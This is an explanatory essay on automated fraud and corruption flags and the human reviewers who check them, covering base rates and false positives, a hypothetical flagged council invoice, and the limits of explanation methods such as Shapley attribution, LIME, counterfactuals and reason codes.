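# Automated fraud and corruption flags that come without reasons: human review and the duty to explain

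## What a flag tells a reviewer and what it leaves out

Automated fraud detection uses software to pick out the few payments, benefit claims, tax returns or public contracts that deserve a closer look. The software usually produces a *flag*, which marks a transaction, claim, contract or person for human attention. Banks call it an alert. Many flags are based on a *risk score*, a number that ranks cases by the estimated likelihood of fraud or corruption. The *reviewer* is the person who then examines the case, such as a bank analyst, a benefits caseworker or a tax inspector.

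*Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, puts the cost of fraud and error to the British taxpayer at between £55 billion and £81 billion for 2023-24. According to the report, the Department for Work and Pensions uses software to flag risky claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and its caseworkers reviewed about 1.15 million cases between 2022-23 and 2024-25.

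Many such systems give reviewers only a score or an alert, without explaining what led to it. China's "Zero Trust" system for spotting corrupt officials became known for this gap. These systems leave out the *reasoning chain*, which is the steps from the data to the suspicion, set out so that a person can check each one. Without it, a reviewer has to guess what the suspicion is before testing it. This is awkward when the case is fraudulent and worse when it is legitimate, because the reviewer then has nothing definite to disprove. In most realistic settings, most flagged cases are legitimate.

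### From data to outcome

*The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade et al., 2021) divides a retail bank's work on fraud into four tasks: alerting, investigation, action and monitoring. Software does the alerting because no staff could look at every payment. People do most of the rest. They investigate alerts and either release the payment or confirm the suspicion, act against suspected fraudsters, and afterwards study what the system missed.

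Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, describe much the same route for credit cards. A transaction that scores above a threshold goes to an analyst, who gathers evidence and writes a report for managers, lawyers or the police. Card companies also review some transactions at random to catch kinds of fraud that are new to the detector. The findings usually go back into the detector as new rules or training data.

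The number of staff available to review flags helps determine who gets flagged. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant payments, sets its alert threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts busy. With more analysts, the threshold could be lower, and payments that had passed unnoticed would be flagged even though nothing about them had changed. Staffing also matters after the flag. The National Audit Office reports that the Department for Work and Pensions has investigated only about half of the available alerts about the earnings of people on Carer's Allowance in each year since 2020-21. An unresolved flag can keep an honest recipient waiting if the check comes before payment, or may let a wrong payment continue if it comes afterwards.

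Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish a decision, which changes how someone allocates resources, from a recommendation, which only suggests such a change. A flag that goes to a reviewer is a recommendation, and the software is *decision support* because it informs a decision that a person formally makes. Tajouri and colleagues remark that decisions made with this support are no less consequential. If a bank suspends a payment as soon as an alert appears, it affects the customer before anyone has reviewed the alert.

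### Where flags come from

Written rules are the simplest source of flags. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, looks for fuel cards used twice in one day. Banks look for several small payments into one account, which may be a scammer's trial run. Data matching is similar. Software compares two sets of records and flags disagreements, such as a benefit claimant who has declared no wages but appears on an employer's payroll. In each case the rule gives the reason for the flag, so a reviewer can check, for example, whether the card really was used twice. But Nesvijevskaia and colleagues note that banks' rules tend either to let fraud through or to stop too many ordinary operations, and that fixed rules adapt badly when fraudsters change their methods.

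A second kind of system learns from past cases. Developers train a model on old transactions labelled "fraud" or "not fraud", and the model scores new ones by their resemblance to the frauds. One software company showed the National Audit Office a tool, trained on past procurement frauds, that searches bid structures and prices for signs of collusion between bidders. The reason for a flag is spread over the whole calculation, which may combine a hundred inputs, none of them suspicious in itself. Some models are simple enough to read directly, but many are not. The short answer to why the model flagged a bid is that it resembles bids investigators caught before. That answer is only as reliable as the old labels, and a fraud that nobody noticed is labelled "not fraud" in the training data.

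Anomaly detectors work without labelled examples of fraud. They mark operations that differ from most others, so they can pick up schemes that nobody has seen before. But an unusual operation is not necessarily dishonest, and a plain anomaly score does not show how the case is unusual. Network analysis, which searches for links between people and companies, gives the reviewer more to check. England's Department for Education has built a tool that maps links between the directors and firms it funds, and it is adding a ranking of training providers by their links to high-risk individuals or providers. A reviewer can look up a shared director in the company register, but the link may not indicate fraud, since people sit on boards together for many reasons.

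Many of the projects the National Audit Office examined combine several techniques, so a single score may depend partly on an easily stated rule and partly on a statistical pattern that nobody can put into words.

### Three meanings of "why"

A reviewer who asks why the system picked a case may want to know how the model computed the score, what facts suggest wrongdoing, or what legal ground there is for acting. An answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another.

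Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an example from credit scoring. It starts from the average applicant's score for the risk of default, which is 0.4. This applicant's low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. This fully explains the arithmetic, and in lending it also comes close to a reason, since someone who has recently failed to repay is a plausible risk.

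A benefits office can know exactly how a fraud score was calculated and still have no evidence of fraud. If low income added 0.2 to the score, for example, the office could explain the increase but would have no fact pointing to deceit, because low income is what entitles people to the benefit. Evidence would have to be something else, such as an employer's payroll entry or a tenancy agreement in another town.

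Researchers who study people affected by automated decisions draw a similar distinction. Tajouri and colleagues separate explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is *correct* serves fairness and contestability better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. According to Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system. All of them are mainly concerned with the affected person, but the reviewer is in much the same position, because testing a suspicion requires knowing what it is.

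American writing on police searches discusses the legal question most sharply. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a computer model, known to be 80% accurate, which predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. She writes that courts have consistently treated this kind of statistical likelihood as too weakly tied to the individual, at least when the statistics came from people. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a similar "Contraband Detector" that uses more than a hundred variables but displays only an address, which four times out of five does hold an illegal weapon. He argues that a judge should still refuse the warrant. An inference is *probable* if it is statistically likely, and *plausible* if it would explain the known facts. Only a plausible inference can be compared with the best innocent explanation of the same facts,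 and a judge given just an address has no facts to explain either way.

*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to Brennan-Marquez, agrees that the American standard for searches depends partly on explanation as well as probability. But it disputes his wider claim that machines cannot supply the explanations that lawful authority requires, and argues that his imaginary device hides flaws in his argument. The objection is fair about what machines could do in principle, but it is little help to a reviewer whose current tool displays a number. The American standard is also demanding and was made for searches of homes and cars. A letter asking a claimant for two payslips needs much less justification.

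For their own work, reviewers need the facts that suggest wrongdoing and the legal ground for the next step. Most tools show at best how they calculated the flag.

### How many flags are wrong

Because fraud is rare, a system can flag more legitimate claims than fraudulent ones even if it catches most fraud. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 legitimate ones.

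| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 legitimate claims in the flagged column are *false positives*. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real fraud or corruption, is 800 divided by 5,750, or about 14%. Roughly six of every seven people whose claims are flagged have done nothing wrong. Flags are still useful because about 1 in 7 flagged claims is fraudulent, compared with 1 in 100 of all claims, but a reviewer would be wrong to read "flagged" as "probably guilty".

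Precision depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how common fraud is. If the office cut the share of legitimate claims it wrongly flags from 5% to 0.5%, it would have 495 false positives and still catch the same 800 frauds, a precision of 62%. If it left the system unchanged but used it on a group in which 10% of claims are fraudulent, precision would be 64%. A buyer therefore learns very little from a precision figure measured on a different population.

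Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out that where 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate is 97% accurate but detects no fraud. In the example here, such a program would be 99% accurate, while the actual system classifies just under 95% of claims correctly. It also matters which measure a debate uses. The 80% in Brennan-Marquez's thought experiment is a precision, so a flag from his device is nearly six times as likely to be correct as one from the system in the table, and he would still refuse a warrant based on it.

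Reviewing the flags also takes time. No public source says how long a payment alert takes to review, so *PixSim* assumes a median of six minutes. At six minutes each, the 5,750 flags would take 575 hours, including 495 spent on legitimate claims. A benefit claim involving a household and several employers would presumably take much longer.

### One flagged invoice

In an invented case, a city council receives an invoice for £18,400 from a roofing firm. The payment system holds it because its risk score of 0.87 is above the threshold of 0.80. The reviewer can see the invoice, the supplier's record and the score.

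Several kinds of fraud could explain the flag. Someone may have submitted the same invoice twice under different numbers. A criminal may have got into the firm's email and substituted his own bank account. The firm may never have done the roof work, or it may belong to the brother of the official who approved it. The explanation could also be innocent. The firm may have changed banks, a storm may have made the job bigger than usual, or a clerk may have made an entry error.

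Each possibility calls for a different check, and the reviewer has to choose. People who investigate computer intrusions face the same problem. *HESP* (2026), a paper on software agents that sort security alerts, describes a burst of failed logins and web errors that looks like an attack with stolen passwords. An authorised security scan or an administration page left open to the public could produce the same burst. Looking up the source address on a list of known threats is slow and may return "malicious", which fits three of the possible causes. Reading the administration page's settings is quick and shows whether that explanation is right, but an investigator will do so only if they have thought of it.

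Suppose a council's system flags a roofing firm's invoice without giving a reason. Discovering that the firm's bank account is new doesn't establish fraud, because the account could belong to a thief or the firm could simply have changed banks. The reviewer could find out which by calling the telephone number the council held before the change. But a reviewer looking for conflicts of interest will spend the time searching the company register, and will learn nothing there about the bank account. If the flag had come with the reasons "bank details changed nine days ago; first invoice since the change", the telephone call would have been the obvious place to start.

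A flag can also come from an error in the data alone. The Department for Education has checked more than 250,000 new apprenticeships against tax records to find training providers who claim money for apprentices without a job. For 7% of them, over 17,000 people, the records did not confirm employment. The reason for these flags was clear, but when the National Audit Office reported in July 2025, the department was still planning the work that would show whether the cause was fraud and error or databases that did not match. Suppose that the roofing firm merged with another firm two years ago, and the council's ledger now lists it under two supplier numbers, so that a contractor the council has used for ten years looks new. A reviewer who saw "new supplier" on the flag would spot the mistake in a minute, but one who sees only 0.87 has no particular reason to check the supplier number.

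Local knowledge often resolves such cases, but the reviewer has to know which context to ask for. At Network Rail, the finance team supplies the context for each anomaly before the counter-fraud team takes up the ones that look like fraud. Security analysts in the study *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said they often could not tell a false alarm from a real one without context such as what a machine is for and whether its traffic is part of normal business.

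A stated reason helps a reviewer decide when to stop checking. The investigation software that Shuster and colleagues built stops when no further line of inquiry is likely to change its assessment. The rule also makes sense for people, if they have a list of lines of inquiry to follow. If the stated suspicion is a duplicate invoice, one search of past payments more or less settles the matter. A reviewer who has only a score of 0.87 may find a valid purchase order and photographs of a new roof, but still not know whether those checks covered whatever raised the score. The reviewer eventually stops because the next case is waiting.

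The reviewer then has to record a reason in the file. Shuster and colleagues hold that investigators must document a convincing reasoning chain whether they call a transaction fraudulent or legitimate. Customers whose payments the bank wrongly suspended ask for explanations, as Nesvijevskaia and colleagues note, and authorities such as Tracfin, the French body that fights money laundering, expect a reasoned report. The analysts in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* complained that reports often fail to record how their writers examined alternatives such as a false positive, which undermines confidence in the conclusion. In the council's case, the note might read "purchase order, photographs and bank details checked, no concerns". That would be accurate, but an auditor who read it a year later could not tell whether the checks had anything to do with the flag.

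Finally, the reviewer reports back to whoever maintains the system. The reviewer can enter "legitimate", and the model will be trained on that label next time. But the reviewer can't enter the correction that would help most, "this supplier is not new, merge the two records", because nobody has told them that the supplier number mattered. Next month's invoice from the same firm may well be flagged again. The "legitimate" label may also be wrong. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues observe that a finding of fraud is much more reliable than a finding of no fraud, since many frauds come to light late or never. If tired reviewers wave through some real frauds, the next version of the model will be trained on those frauds as examples of normal business.

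### Why clearing is harder than confirming

A single piece of evidence can confirm a fraud, such as the roofing firm saying by telephone that the new bank account is not theirs. Clearing the invoice takes more than one document, because the reviewer would have to rule out every scheme that might have produced the score. If the flag states a suspicion, the reviewer can refute it and close the case. Without a stated suspicion, the reviewer can check one detail after another, find nothing wrong, and still have no grounds to close the case.

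Some frauds are also hard to confirm. *PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments that follow an account takeover, where the thief's device leaves traces, but only 55% of those in which a swindler has talked the victim into paying. These percentages are guesses built into the simulator, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because a payment that the real customer ordered looks like any other. Even so, clearing claims is by far the more common task in the base-rate example, where reviewers should clear 4,950 of the 5,750 flagged claims.

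Reviewers can take a shortcut and trust the score. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag, or to overlook something because the software did not flag it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means watching a machine less closely when it usually works, and that attention is central to both. If that is right, a long queue of scores with no indication of where to look is a poor arrangement, even for conscientious reviewers. Some offices hide the score from the reviewer for this reason.

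Low precision can also have the opposite effect, because reviewers who find week after week that six flags in seven were wrong may start to dismiss them on sight. Shuster and colleagues use the term "alert fatigue" for the effect of too many alerts on fraud analysts. Neither a fatigued reviewer who clears a case nor a trusting one who confirms it has examined it properly.

### A flag as a tip

One good defence of flags that come without reasons is that a flag only directs attention, so it needs no more justification than a tip does. If an anonymous caller tells a council's auditor to look at a roofing firm's invoices but doesn't say why, a competent auditor still looks. If the auditor finds a forged signature, nobody will care that the inquiry began with an anonymous call, and if nothing turns up, the auditor closes the file.

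Random checks strengthen the argument. Card companies review some transactions chosen by chance, without any suspicion, and few would object. In the example above, a random check finds fraud once in a hundred tries, while a check of a flagged case finds it about once in seven. It would be odd to accept random checks and reject the more effective method because it lacks an explanation. Even Brennan-Marquez, who would refuse a warrant based on an unexplained prediction, allows a tool's output to be one fact among others, much like the reaction of a drug-sniffing dog. But he adds that the output must be intelligible and that a black box is not acceptable.

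However, the reply works only if the inquiry is in fact independent. An auditor who finds the forged signature no longer needs the caller's tip as evidence. But a reviewer who finds only that the bank account is new, and writes "recent change of bank details, together with a high risk score", may have counted one fact twice, because the change may be what raised the score. The reviewer cannot tell when the score is unexplained. The safe course is to leave the score out of the final weighing and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough.

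The review must also do little harm to the person flagged. Searching the council's own ledger harms nobody, but holding a payment, freezing an account or demanding five years of bank statements is already an action against someone, who may reasonably ask what it is based on. The reviewer must also have the time and authority to close the file when nothing turns up. If an office requires a long justification to clear a case but only a ticked box to confirm one, it is no longer treating its flags as tips.

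The comparison with a tip also fits single cases better than it fits a system. Tips come from people with different knowledge and motives, and they usually contain some allegation, even one as brief as "he doesn't live there". A model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. If it overrates the risk of firms with two supplier numbers, or of claimants who move house often, the same people will face repeated inquiries, even if each one does little harm by itself. Random checks spread that burden evenly. An office that relies on unexplained flags therefore has to find out who gets flagged, and how often inquiries confirm wrongdoing in flagged cases compared with randomly chosen ones.

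## What explanation methods can recover from a scoring model

When a model gives only a score, separate software can try to find the reason afterwards, usually by feeding the model altered versions of the same case and recording how the score changes. The result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. It helps a reviewer only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it gives what actually produced the score rather than just a plausible reason. For example, "the supplier is new" sounds like a good reason to flag an invoice whether or not the model used that fact.

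### Shapley attribution

The most common of these methods for records stored in tables, such as payments and tax returns, is *Shapley attribution*, which is usually computed with the software SHAP. It divides a score among the input features using a rule from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally and depend on one another. In a fraud model, the features correspond to the team members and the score to the winnings.

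Imagine that the features of an invoice arrive one at a time, in random order. Until a feature arrives, the software fills its place with values from other invoices, which are the background data. When the feature arrives, its real value replaces the borrowed ones and the average score changes. The feature's attribution is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the standard formula for a model with d features:

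φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have their real values and the rest take values from the background data, so the last bracket is the change in average score when i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

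The rule is attractive because its attributions add up to the gap between this invoice's score and the background average. It also gives nothing to a feature that never affects the score, and equal shares to two features with identical effects.

Suppose a model scores invoices on two features. A is 1 if the supplier is new and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the invoice is just under the limit above which a senior manager must approve it, and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB, so an invoice with both features scores 0.8. The last term adds 0.4 only when both features are present, which makes sense because a sham supplier would want to avoid the senior manager.

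Suppose the background invoices have neither feature, so they score 0.1. Adding A first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase of 0.2. Adding A after B raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, an increase of 0.6. A's attribution is the average of these two increases, 0.4. For B, the increases are 0.1 and 0.5, so its attribution is 0.3.

If instead none of the background invoices come from new suppliers but half are just under the limit, their average score is 0.15. Adding A first raises the average to 0.55, an increase of 0.4. Adding A after B raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, as before, so A's attribution is the average of the two increases, 0.5. B raises the average by only 0.05 if added first and by 0.25 if added second, so its attribution is 0.15.

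The same flag therefore has two explanations, and the software has made no mistake in either. Other backgrounds give yet more:

| Background invoices | Their average score | New supplier (A) | Just under the limit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| No new suppliers, half just under the limit | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Half from new suppliers, none just under the limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
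| Past frauds, all with both features | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the order of importance is reversed. That background might suit a council that has just replaced most of its contractors. In the last row, neither feature explains anything, because this invoice looks just like those it is compared with.

An attribution explains why this invoice scores higher than a particular set of other invoices, so a reviewer who doesn't know which invoices are in that set can't interpret it. The two numbers also don't show that either feature alone would have left the score at 0.3 or below, which is the most informative fact about the model. Someone who reads "new supplier 0.4, just under the limit 0.3" will probably assume that the supplier alone accounts for half the score.

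Shapley attribution helps a reviewer with only one of the three questions, how the model computed the score. It does not establish that any fact points to wrongdoing or that there is a legal ground for acting. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar criticism of credit scoring, where explanations limited to technical details give the applicant nothing to act on. The paper also cites work in which tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the ones they were used to.

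### Choosing what to compare with

Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* that fraud detection has no obvious reference point for explanations, whereas image recognition often uses an all-black picture. They explained one fraudulent card transaction twice, once by comparing it with only normal transactions and once with only frauds, and repeated this for several kinds of model. The explanations for simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees stayed fairly consistent. Those for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks depended more on the comparison group. This is discouraging because these models most need explaining, but the result rests on a single transaction from one public dataset.

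Psychoula and colleagues suggest choosing a reference that suits the purpose, such as blacklisted accounts if the analyst wants to know how this account differs from them. That seems right, but the reference then becomes part of the explanation, so the screen should display it along with the numbers.

The software also has to decide how to fill in absent features when features are related. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list the main options. The software can use fixed values, such as zero or the average. It can draw values from past records while ignoring the features already present, which keeps the calculation close to the model but can produce impossible invoices, such as one from a two-day-old firm with ten years of payments. Or it can draw only from past records that match the features already present. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can give credit to a feature the model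 never used. If new suppliers nearly always have foreign bank accounts, "foreign account" may get a share of the score just because it tends to occur with "new supplier".

Such relations are common in real data. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) describes a pattern typical of many credit-risk datasets, in which most pairs of features are weakly correlated, with a median of about 0.20, and a few are strongly correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting an attribution and illustrates it with a report on a credit model with 14 features. The example report lists the background data (1,000 training records), the method for filling in absent features, and the checks on the result. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. A reviewer with six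 minutes per alert won't read such a report, but the people who buy or maintain the system could.

Computing time is another constraint. The exact formula requires a calculation for every set of features. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and with 100 the number has 31 digits. SHAP avoids this by sampling the sets or, for models built from decision trees, by using a faster exact method. Psychoula and colleagues still needed about two minutes to explain one transaction from their gradient-boosted model with 600 background records, compared with less than four seconds for logistic regression. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoid the delay by training a second model that predicts the attributions in milliseconds. In their tests, its predictions came close to the results of the slower calculation. They compared eight variants of the method and found that explanations made fraud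 analysts more confident, but no variant made them more accurate.

### What a reviewer may wrongly infer

An attribution can be exact and still mislead anyone who uses it to predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives low scores to small invoices, high scores to those just under a £20,000 approval limit, and low scores again above it. An invoice for £19,900, compared with a background of £5,000 invoices, gets a large positive attribution for its amount. The model would score a £20,500 invoice much lower, but a reviewer who saw this attribution would naturally conclude that larger invoices score higher.

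*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. The result applies to moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks. It covers any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the separate attributions. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, so the attributions for a particular fraud model may be much more reliable, but a reviewer can't tell from the attributions alone whether they are.

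Checking the explanation from outside is also difficult. LIME, an older method, fits a simple model to the complex one in a small region around the flagged case and uses the simple model as the explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) examines how an auditor could test whether the two models match in that region. The auditor needs other cases from inside the region, and the smaller the region, the more data the test requires. With many features, the regions are often exponentially small, so even a large sample of ordinary claims may contain none from inside them. An agency that buys both the score and its explanation from one supplier will then have to trust the supplier for both, unless it can run its own tests on the model.

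Psychoula and colleagues tried to check their explanations by treating the weights of a logistic regression as the true answer. SHAP agreed with eight of the regression's ten most important features, and LIME with seven. This is weak evidence, because the regression scored only 0.533 at separating fraud from normal transactions, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, and a correct explanation of another model that used different features would differ from the regression's.

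### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the result. Brughmans, in *Explainable Techniques to Contribute to a more Fair and Transparent Tax AI*, gives an example from customs. A system marked an import declaration as fraudulent, but would have marked it as compliant if the country of origin had been the United States instead of Colombia and the goods had been avocados instead of bananas. Brughmans notes that SHAP explains the score, while a counterfactual explains the predicted class. The counterfactual is therefore more useful to a reviewer who wonders why the system flagged this declaration.

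Counterfactuals also avoid the choice of background. If the threshold in the invoice example is 0.7, the system would not have flagged the invoice if either the supplier had been established (score 0.2) or the amount had been well under the limit (score 0.3). Both statements are true under any of the backgrounds in the table. Together they show that the flag needed both features, which the attributions did not show.

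A case usually has several counterfactuals, but the screen may show only one. Brughmans lists the choice among explanations as an open problem and mentions moral hazard, since whoever chooses can pick the most convenient one. A customs service might prefer "bananas instead of avocados" to "Colombia instead of the United States", although both changes are in the same sentence and the second may be the one a trader would object to.

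Some counterfactuals make little sense as statements about fraud. *Exploring XAI Methods for Tax Purposes* (Gorski and Tylinski, 2023) shows one for a tax-fraud prediction in which two entries change. A field labelled F931, apparently a payroll form, goes from 1 to 0, and under-reported work hours go from 0 to 2. The entries for an incorrect rate and excess deductions don't change. If the columns mean what their headings suggest, the taxpayer would have avoided the fraud prediction partly by under-reporting *more* hours. This counterfactual may accurately describe a badly trained model, which would be useful to a developer, but an inspector couldn't use it.

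An auditor who can submit many cases to a model can learn a lot from counterfactuals. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor who cannot see the model and wants to know whether it is sensitive to a given feature. A data scientist answers each query with a result and an explanation. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the nearest counterfactual lies in the direction that changes the score fastest, so one honest answer can reveal the relative weight of every feature.

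A counterfactual, like an attribution, explains how a score was calculated, but it can also direct a reviewer to the right record. For the roofing firm that merged and acquired a second supplier number, "would not have been flagged if the supplier were not new" points to the mistake, while "would not have been flagged if the invoice were £2,000 lower" would not help the reviewer find it, even if it is equally correct.

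### Similar cases and network paths

Showing the reviewer similar past cases and what investigators found in them comes closer to explaining which facts suggest wrongdoing. In 2019 Hilde Weerts, Werner van Ipenburg and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed such a method in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, and tried it with fraud analysts at a Dutch bank. Their software retrieves earlier transactions and displays them around the new alert. It measures similarity using the post-hoc explanations as well as the data, so two payments count as similar if they received their scores for similar reasons. For example, a £50 payment and a £5,000 payment might both have received their scores because they involved a new device and a new payee.

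Showing similar past cases is meant to help the analyst judge how far to trust a new alert. If 3 of the 20 most similar cases were fraud, that suggests a precision of about 15% for alerts like it, whatever the score. But with only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, assuming they are a random sample of such alerts. The recorded outcomes also include earlier reviewers' errors, so if everyone has missed a scheme, similar cases will be recorded as legitimate. And because the method measures similarity partly by attributions, different background data could change which cases it selects.

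Past cases can also suggest what to investigate. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) starts with a company whose accounts a detector has marked as anomalous. An explanation method picks out the figures that contributed most, among them short-term provisions, fixed assets and total assets. The software then searches past audit reports for critical remarks about the same items. For provisions, it finds one auditor who could not establish whether a company had set aside enough to meet its liability to workers, and another who found no provision for a pending sales tax bill. These remarks are then reworded as suggestions for the new audit. A suggestion such as "check whether the company has provided for disputed sales tax" gives an auditor something specific to do, which "short-term provisions: high contribution" does not. But the remarks are about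 other companies, and their only link to this one is that they fall under the same heading.

In a network, the explanation can be a path. Suppose a roofing firm's bank account received a payment from the council and two days later sent most of it to a second firm, whose director lives with the official who approved the invoice. A reviewer can check each step separately, and together the steps describe a possible offence. This answers the question about wrongdoing better than the other methods do. But as with shared directors, most links of this kind are innocent, and a large enough network will contain a path between almost any two people.

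The software still has to select a path, and it may do so by how much each link contributed to the score. *SHAP-Guided Risk Path Generation for IRS Auditors*, a preprint on American payroll taxes, takes this approach. It combines models of several kinds of payroll contribution, such as pensions and unemployment insurance, and passes SHAP attributions along a network of linked records to form "risk paths" for auditors. Auditors can check the records along such a path one by one, but the claim that the path is the reason for the flag is at least as uncertain as the attributions.

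### Reason codes

Most reviewers end up seeing a *reason code*, a short standard phrase that names a factor behind a flag. The codes come from lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. A developer who uses a complex model typically ranks the features by their attributions and looks up a prepared phrase for each of the top few. The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested showed phrases derived this way next to a bar chart of the attributions.

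The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* argues that SHAP values can support a lawful refusal notice, provided the lender specifies the reference population carefully, groups the values of each feature so that the codes make sense to a reader, and documents the procedure. The first condition matters because the reference population can change the top code. If the council in the invoice example displays only that code, the reviewer will see "new supplier" under the first two backgrounds and start with the company register, but will see "invoice just under approval limit" under the third and start with the purchase order.

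Codes also depend on what the features are. Psychoula and colleagues worked with a public dataset whose owners had hidden the meaning of many columns for security, leaving names like "M1" and "id_x". They used only 24 of its 433 features, choosing ones that came with some description. A bank knows what its own columns mean, but a feature such as "average gap between payments, weighted by recency" is also hard to put into a phrase.

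A good reason code gives the reviewer a specific fact to check, such as "bank details changed nine days ago" rather than "unusual account activity." The attribution method determines which facts are reported as having raised the score, and an office that relies on codes should test separately whether the method identifies them correctly.

### A test on American tax audits

Most tests of explanation methods have no correct answer to compare against, because nobody knows the real reasons for a complex model's score. *Explainability in the Wild or Wild Explanations*, a study conducted with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses line-by-line tax audits for this comparison. These audits identify the lines that the taxpayer misreported, and an explanation of a high risk score should point to those lines.

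The IRS carries out audits of this kind on randomly selected taxpayers. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), used 71,900 of them from 2010 to 2014. It also had 791,900 ordinary audits from a single year, but it trained its models on the random ones because the IRS selects returns it already suspects for ordinary audits. Even random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

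*Explainability in the Wild* breaks one component of total under-reporting into its lines, applies explanation methods to a model of the total, and compares the results with what auditors found on each line. The quality of the explanations depended on the quality of the model, but even with a theoretically perfect model, they did not accurately capture the true risk of each line.

A correct explanation of a model's score can direct an auditor to the wrong entry on a tax return. Suppose that self-employed people overstate their car expenses by $600 on average, however much they claim, and everyone else reports them correctly. A perfect model of total under-reporting would use only the entry for self-employment, and a Shapley attribution would correctly give that entry all the credit. An auditor who followed the explanation would check whether the person was really self-employed, find that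 they were, and never check the car expenses.

Comparing a return with a background can cause a similar error. If nearly every taxpayer in the background overstates charitable gifts by $300, a return with the same expected overstatement gets an attribution of zero for gifts, even though the auditor would still recover $300 by checking the gifts.

The researchers also estimated the risk of each line directly, without an explanation method, and concluded that this may be more accurate. This makes sense, because an auditor wants to know which lines are wrong, and a model trained to predict that is more likely to get it right than a method that breaks down a prediction about something else. They add that simplistic rules of thumb often overlook the complexity of the risk, so direct estimation doesn't mean going back to a checklist.

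Many offices will not have data detailed enough to train a separate model for each kind of error or fraud. IRS audits record the error on each line, but a bank may record only "fraud" or "not fraud". A council could still begin by asking its reviewers to record which scheme they found, such as a duplicate invoice or a stolen bank account, and train a model for each scheme once it had enough cases. A reviewer who sees the flag "possible duplicate invoice, 0.7" knows where to start, even if the model is complex.

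Explanation methods do not check whether the data behind a score are correct. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five AI systems that help the IRS select its work and found records of data-quality testing for only one. Staff said they had checked the data for the others too. A faithful explanation of a score based on a mistyped entry will lead the auditor to the mistake if the auditor thinks to check the entry rather than assuming the taxpayer is at fault.

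### The argument for interpretable models

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use *interpretable models* for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complex ones. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its calculation as the explanation, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. The formula in the invoice example also qualifies. A reviewer who saw it would learn that the combination matters most, without needing background data or attributions.

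Rudin first argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. This is a strong objection to methods like LIME, which imitate the model with a simpler one. It applies less directly to Shapley attributions, which don't imitate the model and can be exactly right about the arithmetic. But that arithmetic explains less than the reader supposes.

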